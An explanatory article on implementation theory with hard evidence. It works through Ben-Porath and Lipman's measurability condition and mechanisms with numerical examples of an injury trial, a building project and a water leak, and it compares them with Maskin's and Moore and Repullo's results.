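# Implementation with Hard Evidence: Designing Rules for Agents Who Can Prove Their Claims

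## What does it mean to implement an outcome with evidence?

Implementation theory is a branch of economics that studies how to write rules under which self-interested people's choices produce an outcome that someone else has set as the goal. It is part of mechanism design, a field that began with Leonid Hurwicz's work in 1960 and 1972. Implementation theory took its modern form from a paper that Eric Maskin circulated in 1977. Almost all the work since then has assumed that people can only talk. They can say anything, true or false, and what they say does not directly affect their payoffs. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk.

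In courts, tax offices and hiring committees, people back their claims with receipts, X-rays and diplomas, some of which exist only if the claim is true. Ben-Porath and Lipman's *Implementation with partial provability* (2012) and Kartik and Tercieux's *Implementation with Evidence* (2008) brought such hard evidence into the general theory of implementation at about the same time.

A small example from Maskin's Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), illustrates the basic vocabulary. An energy authority has to choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and their rankings of the fuels depend on whether they care mostly about the present (state 1) or the future (state 2).

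| | Alice's ranking, best first | Bob's ranking, best first | Desired fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

The authority is the planner, the party that designs the rules. A state is a full description of the facts that matter, and here it determines what Alice and Bob want. The planner wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. The last column of the table is the social choice function, usually written *f*, which gives one desired outcome for each state.

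Alice and Bob know the state, but the planner does not. Economists call this complete information. Strictly, the state is common knowledge among the agents, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, gives the example of a home owner and a contractor who both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, although no court could verify the number. The assumption suits small groups with a shared history better than large ones. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, suggest reading much of the literature as working out what this assumption implies.

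A mechanism consists of a set of possible messages for each agent and a rule that assigns an outcome to each combination of messages. Theorists most often predict what agents will do using Nash equilibrium, a combination of messages in which no agent can get an outcome he prefers by changing only his own message.

### One good equilibrium is not enough

Suppose the authority asks Alice and Bob to report the state at the same time. If both report state 1, it supplies oil, and if both report state 2, it supplies gas. Whether this rule works depends on what the authority does when the reports differ.

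Maskin first tries tossing a coin between oil and gas when Alice and Bob report different states. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2, while Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always reports state 1. Their reports always differ, so the planner tosses the coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

We can replace the coin in Maskin's example with a threat. If the reports differ, the consumers get no energy at all, which both rank below every fuel. Honesty is then an equilibrium, since whoever departs from an honest joint report causes a blackout. But the same threat also sustains a joint lie. If both report state 2 when the state is really 1, they get gas. Bob ranks gas last among the fuels, but he prefers it to a blackout, so he sticks to the lie. Gas is Alice's favourite fuel, so she has a motive to bring this about, and she only has to convince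 Bob that she will report state 2 for him to do the same. In state 2, Bob is the one with a motive to lie, because a joint report of state 1 gets him oil.

This mechanism achieves partial implementation: in each state at least one equilibrium gives the desired outcome. Full implementation requires that every equilibrium give it. (Usage varies. Kartik and Tercieux treat "weak" as another word for partial, while the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, uses "weak" where every equilibrium is optimal and "full" where, in addition, every optimum is an equilibrium. When the goal names a single outcome per state, the Academy's distinction makes no difference.)

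Changing the punishment from a blackout to coal achieves full implementation here. In state 1, Bob prefers coal to gas, so he no longer goes along with a false report of state 2. Reporting state 1 is his best choice whatever Alice does, and Alice also reports state 1 because she prefers oil to coal. In state 2, Alice won't go along with a false report of state 1, because she now prefers coal to oil. Each state therefore has exactly one equilibrium, which yields the right fuel. This works only because preferences change between the states. Bob prefers coal to gas in state 1 but gas to coal in state 2, and Alice's ranking of coal and oil also reverses.

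Surplus equilibria also arise outside the blackout example. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade if the bid exceeds the ask. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a finding by Leininger, Linhart and Radner that this simple institution has infinitely many equilibria, some as efficient as private information permits and some that benefit no one. The problem remains with more agents. With three or more, the planner can ask everyone for the state and disregard a lone dissenter. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, since no single agent can change the result, but that there are also many dishonest equilibria. If all the agents report the same false state, none of them can change the result by telling the truth alone.

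When a mechanism has several stages, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that an agent would not carry out. For example, under the blackout rule, Alice could report first and Bob could report after hearing her. In state 1 there is then a Nash equilibrium in which Bob plans to report state 1 no matter what, and Alice, fearing the blackout, reports state 1 too. Bob's plan is a bluff, because if Alice did report state 2, he would choose gas over no energy. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs by requiring that the agents' plans form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

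We can find the subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game by working backwards. Bob will match whatever Alice reports, so Alice reports state 2 and gets gas in both states. Gas is the wrong fuel in state 1, so here the stricter standard removes the good outcome along with the bluff. Maskin and Sjostrom think stricter standards help the planner more often than they hurt. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed how much a planner can gain from mechanisms with at most three stages, in reasonable circumstances even with only two agents. Ben-Porath and Lipman mostly use subgame-perfect equilibrium, while Kartik and Tercieux mostly use Nash equilibrium.

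### Why talk fails in an injury trial

Ben-Porath and Lipman open with a personal injury trial. The judge wants compensation to equal the damage the plaintiff suffered. The plaintiff and the defendant know the damage, but the judge does not. Whatever the damage is, the plaintiff prefers a larger award and the defendant a smaller one, so each party ranks the possible awards the same way in every state.

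A game consists of the players, the messages they can send, the outcome each combination of messages produces, and the players' rankings of the outcomes. In any mechanism where the two parties only talk, none of these depends on the state. The messages are the same because anyone can say anything, the rule from messages to outcomes is the same because the judge fixed it without knowing the state, and the rankings are the same by assumption. The parties therefore play the same game, with the same equilibria, whether the damage is $10,000 or $50,000. Full implementation would require all of those equilibria to give $10,000 in the first case and $50,000 in the second, which is impossible. Extra rounds of questioning or heavier fines do not help, because the game would still be the same in both cases. The argument also holds without Nash equilibrium, since any method of prediction gives the same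 answer when applied twice to the same game.

This argument doesn't rule out partial implementation, which is a good reason not to be satisfied with partial implementation. Suppose the judge asks both parties to state the damage, awards that figure if they agree, and fines each of them $100,000 if they don't. Agreeing on $10,000 is an equilibrium when the damage is $10,000, and agreeing on $50,000 is an equilibrium when the damage is $50,000, so the rules achieve partial implementation. But both agreements are equilibria in both states, so nothing in the rules ties the award to the actual damage.

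In a trial, a stubborn plaintiff who insists on $50,000 leaves the defendant to choose between paying that and paying the fine. The parties therefore seem unlikely to settle on the truth just because it stands out, though Serrano does mention the appeal of truth-telling as a focal point.

Many other situations have this structure. Every department in an organization wants more of a fixed budget, regardless of which would use it best. Lipman and Seppi, in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, list lobbying, advertising and political debates alongside trials as settings where the parties care about the decision and not about the facts themselves. In all of these, a planner who wants different outcomes in different states needs something other than preferences to differ between them.

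### What an agent can prove

Evidence can supply the difference. Let *S* be the set of all possible states, and call any set of states an event. For example, "the damage is at least $30,000" is the event containing every state in which the damage is at least that large. Ben-Porath and Lipman describe agent *i*'s evidence by a list *M_i(s)* of the events that the agent can prove when the true state is *s*. A state now specifies what each agent can prove as well as what each agent wants.

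Suppose the damage in the trial is 10, 30 or 50 thousand dollars, and the plaintiff keeps receipts for her treatment. She can show some or all of them but cannot produce receipts for treatment she never had.

| True damage | Events the plaintiff can prove |
|---|---|
| 10 | *S* |
| 30 | *S*, {30, 50} |
| 50 | *S*, {30, 50}, {50} |

Proving *S* conveys no information, since *S* contains every state. Receipts for 30 prove the event {30, 50}, because a plaintiff with damage of 50 could have shown the same receipts and withheld the rest.

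The lists have to satisfy two requirements. First, nobody can prove a falsehood, so if an event is in *M_i(s)*, then *s* belongs to that event. Second, if an agent can prove an event in one state, he can prove it in every state that the event contains. This second requirement is closer to bookkeeping than to an extra assumption about the world, because an item of evidence proves exactly the set of states in which the agent could have presented it. If receipts for 30 were available at damage of 30 but not at damage of 50, they would prove {30}, and the table should have listed them that way.

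An item refutes a state if the agent could not have presented it in that state. If the true state is *s*, agent *i* can refute *s′* exactly when *M_i(s)* contains an item that is not in *M_i(s′)*. Often an agent can refute *s′* when the truth is *s* but cannot refute *s* when the truth is *s′*. For example, the plaintiff can refute both lower figures if the damage is 50, but if it is 10 she cannot refute any other figure, and neither can the defendant if he has no evidence of his own.

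A mechanism with evidence lets each agent send a pair, a cheap-talk message and an item of evidence, and the outcome may depend on both. In state *s* the agent can choose his item only from *M_i(s)*. That restriction is what breaks the argument of the previous section of the trial: the rankings still don't move, but the available moves do, so the games differ. Full implementation keeps its meaning, with every equilibrium giving *f(s)* in every state *s*. With the receipts in the table the judge's task is even easy. She awards the lowest damage consistent with what the plaintiff shows, the plaintiff shows everything because she wants more, and the award equals the damage. (In general, when preferences never vary, some agent's evidence has to differ wherever the desired outcome does, a condition called measurability.)

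In Kartik and Tercieux's model, an agent can present any item of evidence in any state but may incur a cost for doing so. Evidence is hard when this cost is either zero or larger than anything the agent could gain from a better outcome.

The receipts made life easy because they show that the damage is high, which the plaintiff is keen to show. Showing that something is absent is much harder. Ben-Porath and Lipman explain why with a piano player, an example they trace to Mike Peters. There is one agent and there are two states: *p*, in which he can play the piano, and *np*, in which he cannot. The evidence is

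*M(p)* = {*S*, {*p*}} and *M(np)* = {*S*}.

Someone who can play the piano can prove it by performing a piece. Someone who can't play can only hit keys at random, which proves nothing, because a good pianist could make the same noise. So a pianist can refute the claim that he can't play, but someone who can't play has no way to refute the claim that he can.

Wealth works in much the same way. Someone who owns ten units of a good can prove that he owns at least seven by putting seven on the table, but he cannot prove that he owns exactly ten, since he might have more at home.

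### Presenting everything, and presenting nothing

Many results in this literature assume that evidence is normal, meaning that each agent can present a single message that proves everything he can prove. Formally, the intersection of all the events in *M_i(s)* is itself in *M_i(s)*. This intersection is the set of states consistent with all of the agent's evidence.

Suppose a plaintiff has hurt her back, her knee or both, and has an X-ray for each injury. The back X-ray proves {back only, both} and the knee X-ray proves {knee only, both}. Together they prove {both}. If the court will look at both X-rays, her evidence is normal. If the court has time for only one exhibit, or a page limit that one exhibit uses up, she can refute either "knee only" or "back only" but not both, and normality fails. This is why Kartik and Tercieux interpret normality as the absence of time constraints. An agent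 can have normal evidence without having much of it. The man who cannot play the piano has no evidence to present, so he satisfies the condition trivially.

A planner can sometimes get around the limit by calling the plaintiff back for a second hearing, where she shows the other X-ray. To get a result that holds without normality, Ben-Porath and Lipman therefore consider only mechanisms in which each agent presents evidence at most once.

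Presentation is also voluntary. The planner can attach any reward or punishment to what an agent presents, but whenever an agent has a turn to present evidence, he chooses freely from what he has. Kartik and Tercieux call evidence inalienable in this sense. Ben-Porath and Lipman argue that even a draconian court order to hand over documents is usually only a strong incentive, because the court does not know whether the documents exist. If it knows they are in a particular bank safe and has the authority to seize them, there is no incentive problem to study. Ben-Porath and Lipman also do not let the planner forbid agents to present particular items, because forbidding the pianist to make random noise comes close to forcing him to play, but none of their results depend on this.

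The difference between an incentive and compulsion matters because some people have no evidence to present. Suppose the plaintiff has no receipts, and the only proof of a severe injury is a scan in the defendant's files. If the injury is severe, the defendant would rather withhold the scan. If it is mild, no scan exists, and he cannot prove that. He presents nothing in either case. A large enough fine for presenting nothing would make him produce the scan if he had it, but he would also have to pay the fine if there were no scan. The judge cannot tell the two cases apart, but the plaintiff knows the state. A rule that brings out the scan without fining a defendant who has none must therefore use what she knows.

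## Which outcomes can be secured once agents can prove things?

In the scan case, the judge can pay the plaintiff to speak up when the defendant lies, but it is hard to do this without also paying her to accuse a defendant who is telling the truth. Ben-Porath and Lipman's mechanism solves this problem, and a longer version works for any number of agents and states. It requires only a weak condition on the evidence, and when preferences do not vary with the state, no mechanism works under a weaker one.

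### How much must the evidence differ?

The requirement is measurability. A social choice function *f* satisfies it if, for every pair of states *s* and *s′*,

*M_i(s)* = *M_i(s′)* for every agent *i* implies *f(s)* = *f(s′)*.

In other words, if every agent has exactly the same evidence in two states, the planner must want the same outcome in both.

*Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2021) gives the example of a government that wants to allow a building project if the threat to the environment is low, shrink it if the threat is medium and scrap it if the threat is high. The construction firm always wants as much built as possible, and an environmental organisation always wants as little as possible. Both know how serious the threat is.

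| True threat | Events the firm can prove | Events the organisation can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Low | *S* | *S* |
| Medium | *S*, {medium, high} | *S* |
| High | *S*, {medium, high}, {high} | *S*, {high} |

No two rows are the same, so the government's goal is measurable. If the firm could prove nothing when the threat was medium, the first two rows would be identical, and the goal would not be measurable because it requires different outcomes for low and medium threats.

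Ben-Porath and Lipman show in Proposition 1 that if preferences do not vary with the state and some mechanism implements *f*, then *f* is measurable. The proof extends the argument about talk in the injury trial. Suppose a mechanism implements *f*, and each agent has the same evidence in state *s* as in state *s′*. Whenever an agent moves, he chooses a cheap-talk message and an item of evidence, and his options for both are the same in the two states. So the agents can make the same sequences of moves in *s* and *s′*. The rules and the agents' rankings are the same too, so the mechanism produces the same game in both states, with the same equilibria. Because the mechanism implements *f* in both states, those equilibria must all give both *f(s)* and *f(s′)*. Hence *f(s)* = *f(s′)*, as measurability requires.

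The proof requires fixed preferences, but it holds for any equilibrium concept and any number of stages, whether or not evidence is normal. In the earlier example, the energy authority got the right fuel in both states without any evidence because Alice's and Bob's rankings differed between the states.

Measurability is a weak condition, since a single difference in one agent's evidence is enough to separate two states. The scan case satisfies it even though the only evidence is a scan the defendant would rather withhold.

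### Ben-Porath and Lipman's Theorem 1

Theorem 1 shows that measurability is also sufficient, under some conditions on money. Agent *i*'s payoff is *v_i(a, s)* + *t_i*, where *v_i(a, s)* is the monetary value to him of outcome *a* in state *s*, and *t_i* is the transfer he receives, or pays if it is negative. Let *V* be the most that any change of outcome could be worth to any agent in any state. The stakes are bounded if *V* is finite.

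The theorem applies when there are at least two agents, the stakes are bounded, the planner can impose transfers larger than *V*, and *f* is measurable. Under these conditions, there is a mechanism that implements *f* in subgame-perfect equilibrium. In this mechanism, the agents move one at a time, each sees all the earlier moves, and nobody presents evidence more than once. Transfers occur only off the equilibrium path. With three or more agents, the planner can also make the transfers add up to zero after every possible sequence of moves (budget balance).

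Payments that are part of the desired outcome don't count as transfers here. In a trial, for example, the damages are part of *f*, and the defendant does pay them in equilibrium. The theorem doesn't require normal evidence, and its only restriction on preferences is the bound. The agents' preferences may be opposed or aligned, and they may or may not vary with the state.

### The scan case in numbers

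Ben-Porath and Lipman illustrate the theorem with two agents and two states, *s₁* and *s₂*. Agent 1 can prove *s₁* when it is true, and nobody can prove anything else. The scan case fits this description, with the defendant as agent 1, the plaintiff as agent 2 and a severe injury as *s₁*.

Suppose the judge wants to award 15 thousand dollars for a severe injury and 5 thousand for a mild one. The wrong award then shifts 10 thousand from one party to the other, so *V* is 10, counting in thousands. The judge sets a fine *F* of 12 and a reward for proof, *ε*, of 1. The mechanism has three stages:

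1. The defendant claims that the injury is severe or that it is mild.
2. The plaintiff accepts the claim or challenges it. If she accepts, the judge makes the award that fits the claim, and the case ends.
3. If she challenges, the defendant may show the scan. The award still fits his claim, whatever he shows, but both parties also face the transfers below.

| Transfers to defendant and plaintiff | He claimed "severe" | He claimed "mild" |
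|---|---|---|
| He shows the scan | −12, −12 | −12, +12 |
| He shows nothing | −13, +12 | −13, −12 |

We can solve this by working backwards. In stage 3 the defendant can no longer change the award, and showing the scan saves him 1. He therefore shows it if it exists, that is, if the injury is severe.

The plaintiff can predict this in stage 2. If the injury is severe, a challenge leads to the upper row of the table, so she gains 12 by challenging a claim of "mild" and loses 12 by challenging "severe". If the injury is mild, a challenge leads to the lower row, so she gains 12 by challenging "severe" and loses 12 by challenging "mild". In both states she challenges false claims and accepts true ones.

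Back in stage 1, the defendant compares his total payoffs:

| True injury | His claim | Her response | His award payment | His transfer | His total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Severe (true) | Accepts | −15 | 0 | −15 |
| Severe | Mild (false) | Challenges | −5 | −12 | −17 |
| Mild | Mild (true) | Accepts | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Mild | Severe (false) | Challenges | −15 | −13 | −28 |

He tells the truth in both states, the plaintiff accepts, and the judge makes the right award without seeing a scan or collecting a fine.

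The calculation hardly uses the fact that the defendant wants to pay less. Suppose instead that he secretly wanted the plaintiff to have the larger award and valued this at 10. If the injury were mild, a false claim of "severe" would gain him 10 and cost him 13. The plaintiff's preferences matter even less in stage 2, because the award is the same whether or not she challenges, and only the transfer is at stake. Even if she would like the false claim to stand, she still does better by challenging it. (This assumes that the defendant cannot bribe her to keep quiet.)

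In the severe state, a defendant who falsely claims "mild" and faces a challenge produces the very scan that exposes him, because he has already lost at least 12 and the scan keeps him from losing 13. The reward of 1 is essential because without it he would be equally happy to withhold the scan. There would then be an equilibrium in which he planned to withhold it, the plaintiff did not dare to challenge him, and he got away with "mild". The fine also has to be large enough that lying costs more than telling the truth. If *F* were 8, lying in the severe state would cost the defendant 5 + 8 = 13, which is less than the 15 he would pay for telling the truth.

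A defendant who truthfully claims "mild" has no scan, so he would pay 13 if the plaintiff challenged him. The mechanism keeps the fine for presenting nothing, but the honest defendant never pays it in equilibrium, because only a challenge can trigger it and the plaintiff would lose 12 by challenging him.

The order of moves also matters. In the severe state there is a Nash equilibrium in which the defendant claims "mild" and plans to withhold the scan if challenged, and the plaintiff accepts the claim for fear of losing 12. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because, once challenged, the defendant would rather show the scan and pay 12 than withhold it and pay 13. But withholding it would cost him only 1 more and would cost the plaintiff 12, so before challenging him she has to be very sure that he won't withhold it out of spite or by mistake.

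### Many agents and many states

In the general mechanism, agents take turns claiming what the state is. When agent *i* names a state *c*, the next agent (agent 1, if *i* is the last) either agrees or challenges by naming another state *d*. If he agrees, it is the next agent's turn. If he challenges, *i* presents one item of evidence, and the game ends with the outcome that *f* gives for *c*, plus transfers.

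The two named states tell the planner what to look for:

- If *i* would have an item in *d* that refutes *c*, the challenge succeeds when he presents such an item and fails when he doesn't.
- If he would have no such item, but would have an item in *c* that refutes *d*, the challenge fails when he presents such an item and succeeds when he doesn't.
- If he would have the same evidence in *c* and *d*, the challenge is pointless, and both agents pay *F*.

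In the first two cases, the challenger receives *F* if he succeeds and pays *F* if he fails. Agent *i* pays *F* if he presents the item and *F* + *ε* if he does not.

Suppose *i*'s claim misrepresents his own evidence, meaning that he would have different evidence in *c* than in the true state. The challenger can then win by naming the true state. If *i* has an item that refutes *c*, he presents it to save *ε*. If he has none, the planner looks for an item that refutes the true state and finds none. Either way the challenger collects *F*, which is more than he could gain from any outcome by letting the game continue. If *i*'s claim represents his evidence correctly, every challenge fails. Backward induction from the last agent's turn then shows that nobody misrepresents his own evidence or makes a challenge in equilibrium.

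An agent may still name the wrong state. Suppose the threat in the building example is medium. If the firm says "low", the organisation challenges with "medium", and the firm has to show its evidence for {medium, high}. If the firm says "high", the organisation challenges with "medium", and the firm cannot produce the proof of a high threat that would defeat the challenge. So the firm says "medium". The organisation, however, can say either "low" or "medium" without risking a challenge, since it has nothing to show in either state. If it says "low", the planner looks for a state in which the firm has the same evidence as at medium and the organisation has the same evidence as at low. Only medium fits, so the government shrinks the project.

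That last step relies on measurability. After all the turns, the planner knows what each agent can prove but may not know the state. If more than one state fits, every agent has the same evidence in all of them, so measurability guarantees that *f* assigns them the same outcome.

The mechanism does not need normal evidence because a challenge never requires more than one item. Suppose the plaintiff has X-rays of her back and her knee, but the court has time for only one exhibit. If she hurt both but claims to have hurt only her knee, the defendant can challenge with "both", and the back X-ray alone refutes her claim. Banerjee and colleagues later found a mechanism for two or more agents in which everyone moves at once, so Nash equilibrium is sufficient, but they assume that each agent can present all his evidence together.

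Budget balance is a problem with two agents because both lose money when a challenge fails. In the scan case, their transfers after a failed challenge add up to −24 or −25. The judge cannot return this money to either agent without weakening the incentives the fines create. If there is a third agent, the judge can give the money to him.

### What the planner must know

The planner doesn't have to know what the agents want. To choose *F*, she only needs a number larger than what any change of outcome is worth to any agent, and overestimating does no harm in theory because nobody pays in equilibrium. Ben-Porath and Lipman also show that, instead of the payoff formula above, it is enough to assume that each agent prefers more money to less, doesn't care about the other agents' transfers, and would give up any outcome to avoid a large enough fine.

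For the mechanism as described, the planner has to know what evidence each agent could present in each state. Ben-Porath and Lipman have a more complicated version in which she only needs to know that *some* agent's evidence differs whenever the desired outcome does, but this version requires normal evidence.

The bound on stakes may be hard to meet in practice. A defendant with only 6 thousand dollars cannot pay a fine of 12 thousand, and if the outcome is a prison sentence or control of a company, the fine needed to outweigh it may be more than a court could collect. A spiteful plaintiff might also challenge an honest claim if he would accept losing 12 thousand to make the defendant lose 13 thousand.

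### When a choice does the work of proof

Ben-Porath and Lipman adapted their mechanism from one in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988), where agents have no evidence. In the original mechanism, an agent whose claim is challenged chooses between two outcomes, and his choice shows whether he was telling the truth.

The energy authority could use such a mechanism if it can levy fines. Alice claims a state, and Bob accepts or challenges her claim. If he accepts, the authority supplies the fuel that fits the claim. If he challenges, Alice pays 12 and chooses whether the authority supplies oil or coal. Since she pays 12 whichever she chooses, she picks the fuel she prefers, which is oil in state 1 and coal in state 2. Bob receives 12 if her choice contradicts her claim and pays 12 if it does not. As long as no change of fuel is worth more than 10 to either of them, Bob challenges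 only false claims, and Alice tells the truth.

This mechanism needs what economists call a preference reversal. For each pair of states that call for different outcomes, some agent must prefer one outcome to another in the first state and the reverse in the second. The method is powerful where such reversals exist. Moore and Repullo show that, in the version for agents who value money, each agent's preferences need to be known to only one other agent if there are more than two agents. *Subgame perfect implementation* (Vartiainen, 2007) later gave a complete account of what planners can achieve with subgame-perfect equilibrium and no evidence.

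The trial has no preference reversal, because the defendant prefers the lower of any two awards whether the injury is severe or mild. The judge can still separate the states by letting him either show the scan and pay 12 or show nothing and pay 13. He takes the first option if the injury is severe, but he can't take it if the injury is mild.

Ben-Porath and Lipman make the parallel exact by treating the presentation of evidence as part of the outcome and supposing that an agent could present an item he doesn't have at a cost *K* greater than *ε*. The defendant then prefers showing the scan in the severe state, where −12 is better than −13, and showing nothing in the mild state, where −13 is better than −12 − *K*. This preference reversal exists for any preferences over awards, because the award is the same whether or not he shows the scan. The calculation also suggests why the mechanism can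 still work when forgery is possible but costs more than the reward for proof.

Despite the parallel, Theorem 1 is not a corollary of Moore and Repullo's results. In their setting the planner controls every part of the outcome, whereas here an agent controls his own evidence and may decline to present it. Evidence that does not exist is also impossible to present, not just undesirable to present as in the imitation, so some lines of play in the imitation are missing from the real game. Ben-Porath and Lipman say that both differences can be handled, but they find it simpler to prove the theorem directly.

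Both mechanisms rely on people reasoning backwards about what others would do after a challenge. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory test of Moore and Repullo's mechanism with buyers and sellers. The mechanism failed to bring out the truth in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth. The experiment involved no hard evidence, so it doesn't test Theorem 1 directly, but the plaintiff in the scan case has to make much the same prediction as the challengers in Moore and Repullo's mechanism.

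With evidence, a planner can also base outcomes on facts that no agent's preferences reflect. Ben-Porath and Lipman give the example of a public commission that divides money among projects. Its members may favour a project because it is near their homes or would benefit their relatives. A member's choice between two projects could reveal these personal interests, but the planner wants to ignore them. If the members can document the merits of the projects, and their evidence differs whenever the best allocation differs, then by Theorem 1 she can choose on the merits without finding out which members have something to gain.

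## How small can the payments be, and how simple the rules?

Theorem 1 requires fines larger than anything at stake, which the agents may be unable to pay. Ben-Porath and Lipman's second mechanism needs only tiny payments. Their Theorem 2 states that if there are at least three agents, their evidence is normal and *f* is measurable, then for any *ε* > 0 there is a mechanism that implements *f* in Nash equilibrium and never pays or charges any agent more than *ε*.

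All the agents move once, at the same time. The transfers add up to zero whatever the agents do, and in equilibrium there are none. The stakes can be unbounded, because the planner no longer needs a fine that outweighs them. She needs to know nothing about the agents' preferences except that each wants more money for himself and doesn't care about the others' transfers.

### A leak that nobody wants found

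Ben-Porath and Lipman explain the mechanism with an example that has three agents and three states. Agent 1 can prove the first state when it is true, agent 2 can prove the second, and nobody can prove anything else.

Suppose a water company has to decide where to dig. There may be a leak under Nora's house, a leak under Omar's house, or no leak. Nora, Omar and their neighbour Petra all know which is true. Digging would close the road they share, so each of them would pay $10,000 to prevent it, wherever the leak is.

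| State | Nora can prove | Omar can prove | Petra can prove | Desired outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak at Nora's | *S*, {leak at Nora's} | *S* | *S* | dig at Nora's |
| Leak at Omar's | *S* | *S*, {leak at Omar's} | *S* | dig at Omar's |
| No leak | *S* | *S* | *S* | don't dig |

Each neighbour sends the company an item of evidence, a claim about the state, a requested outcome and an integer. Call a claim *backed* if the sender presents exactly the evidence that she would have if the claim were true. Nora backs a claim of "leak at Nora's" by sending a photograph of it, while Petra, who never has any evidence, can back any claim by sending none. The company sets a reward of 2 dollars, 1 from each of the other two neighbours, and follows three rules:

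1. If all three make the same backed claim, the company does what that claim calls for, and nobody pays anything.
2. If exactly two make the same backed claim, the company still does what it calls for. If the third neighbour's evidence refutes the claim, each of the other two pays her 1 dollar. If not, nobody pays.
3. In every other case, whoever named the largest integer gets the outcome she requested and 1 dollar from each of the others.

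Suppose the leak is at Nora's. It is an equilibrium for all three to say so and for Nora to send her photograph. Omar wants to stop the digging, but if he alone claims there is no leak, rule 2 applies and the company digs anyway. He can't collect the reward either, because nobody can refute a true claim.

Suppose instead that all three claim there is no leak. This suits everyone, but Nora can do better by sending her photograph. Rule 2 then applies, so the company still doesn't dig, and she collects 2 dollars. The joint lie is therefore not an equilibrium.

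Two dollars is enough because Nora's choice affects nothing else. In the challenge mechanism, the defendant's claim determined the award, so the fine had to outweigh the award. Here, no neighbour can change the outcome alone while the other two agree. (The company must be willing to leave a leak in the ground after seeing a photograph of it. If Nora expected it to dig after all, she would keep the photograph to herself.)

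The three neighbours also can't agree that the leak is at Omar's when it is at Nora's, because Omar would need to support the claim with a photograph of a leak that doesn't exist.

Split claims fail for another reason. Suppose Nora and Petra claim that there is no leak, while Omar claims that there is one at Nora's. Petra can switch to "leak at Omar's", so that all three claims differ and rule 3 applies. If she also names the largest integer and requests the outcome she would have had without switching, she receives 2 dollars instead of nothing.

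That leaves the cases in which rule 3 already applies. Anyone who hasn't named the largest integer is paying 1 dollar. If she named a larger integer than everyone else, she would instead receive 2 dollars, and she could request the current outcome or one she likes better. Since there is always a larger integer, at least two neighbours have a reason to change their messages. Every equilibrium therefore falls under rule 1, with all three telling the truth.

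Petra's switch requires a state that nobody has claimed, and with only two states there may not be one. In the general proof, Ben-Porath and Lipman therefore make payments depend on the integers whenever a single agent disagrees with the others. If he refutes their claim, he and whichever of the others named the largest integer each receive *ε*/2. If he refutes nothing, that other agent receives the whole *ε*, and the dissenter helps to pay for it. Any disagreement then leads agents to compete to name the largest integer.

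The mechanism needs normal evidence because agents have to support their claims in a single message. If a court will look at only one X-ray, for instance, a plaintiff can't prove that she hurt both her back and her knee, because someone who hurt only her back could supply the back X-ray, and someone who hurt only her knee could supply the knee X-ray.

### Objecting without a photograph

Ben-Porath and Lipman modelled these rules on Repullo's *A simple proof of Maskin's theorem on Nash implementation* (1987). Maskin's theorem applies to three or more agents who can make claims but cannot prove them, and it requires two conditions.

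The main condition is monotonicity. If *f(s)* and *f(s′)* differ, then in state *s* some agent must like *f(s)* at least as much as some outcome *a*, but in state *s′* prefer *a* to *f(s)*. The other condition, no veto power, requires the planner to want any outcome that all the agents, or all but one, rank first. When agents can pay one another, no veto power holds automatically, because each agent's favourite outcome includes the largest possible payment from the others.

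In Repullo's mechanism, each agent names a state, an outcome and an integer. If all of them name the same state, the planner implements the outcome prescribed for that state. If one agent dissents, the planner supposes that the others are right about the state and compares the outcome he named with the one prescribed for that state. If he would prefer the outcome he named, she ignores him. If he would like it less, she gives it to him. When the disagreement is wider, the agent who named the largest integer chooses the outcome.

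The energy authority's problem shows why this works. Suppose there is a third consumer, and all three claim state 2 when the true state is 1. The authority would then supply gas, but Bob objects and asks for coal. If the state really were 2, he would prefer gas to coal and have no reason to ask. The authority therefore gives him coal, which he prefers in state 1, so the joint lie fails. In state 2, Alice can defeat a joint claim of state 1 in the same way, by asking for coal instead of oil.

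Bob's request serves the same purpose as Nora's photograph, but it is convincing only because he ranks gas and coal differently in the two states. The authority has to know both rankings to judge the request, whereas the water company doesn't need to know what Nora thinks about digging. Bob needs no evidence or reward, though, since he gains from the change of fuel.

### What is wrong with naming the largest number?

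Rule 3 and the last step of Repullo's mechanism are both integer games. In equilibrium, nobody's integer matters. Theorists include such games to rule out equilibria in which agents disagree.

Banerjee and colleagues trace the standard complaint about the integer game to Matthew Jackson in 1992. The game eliminates bad outcomes only because it has no equilibrium. Whatever number Nora names, Omar wants to name a larger one, and then Nora does too. If Omar picks his number at random in a way that gives every integer some chance, Nora has no best reply, because a larger number always improves her odds. Theorists can conclude that the neighbours won't settle on a disagreement, but they can't say what the neighbours would do if they did disagree.

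A modulo game doesn't need infinitely many numbers. Each agent picks a number from a short list, the planner divides the sum by the number of agents, and the remainder determines who wins. Any loser could have won by picking a different number, so there is no equilibrium in which each agent picks a definite number. But agents can also choose at random, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. If each agent picks every number with equal probability, nobody can improve his chances by doing anything else, so the game has a mixed equilibrium, which the planner doesn't want.

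Ben-Porath and Lipman's proof of Theorem 2 covers mixed strategies but still relies on agents always wanting to name a larger integer. They consider mechanisms in which agents move one at a time more appealing than integer games.

### A state and one item of evidence

In the version of Banerjee, Chen and Sun's mechanism that *Theoretical Economics* published in 2024, each agent sends only a claim about the state and one item of evidence. Economists call this a direct revelation mechanism. It uses neither integers nor successive moves. Assuming normal evidence, a finite number of states and bounded stakes, Banerjee and colleagues prove that it implements every measurable *f* in Nash equilibrium, including mixed equilibria, with two or more agents.

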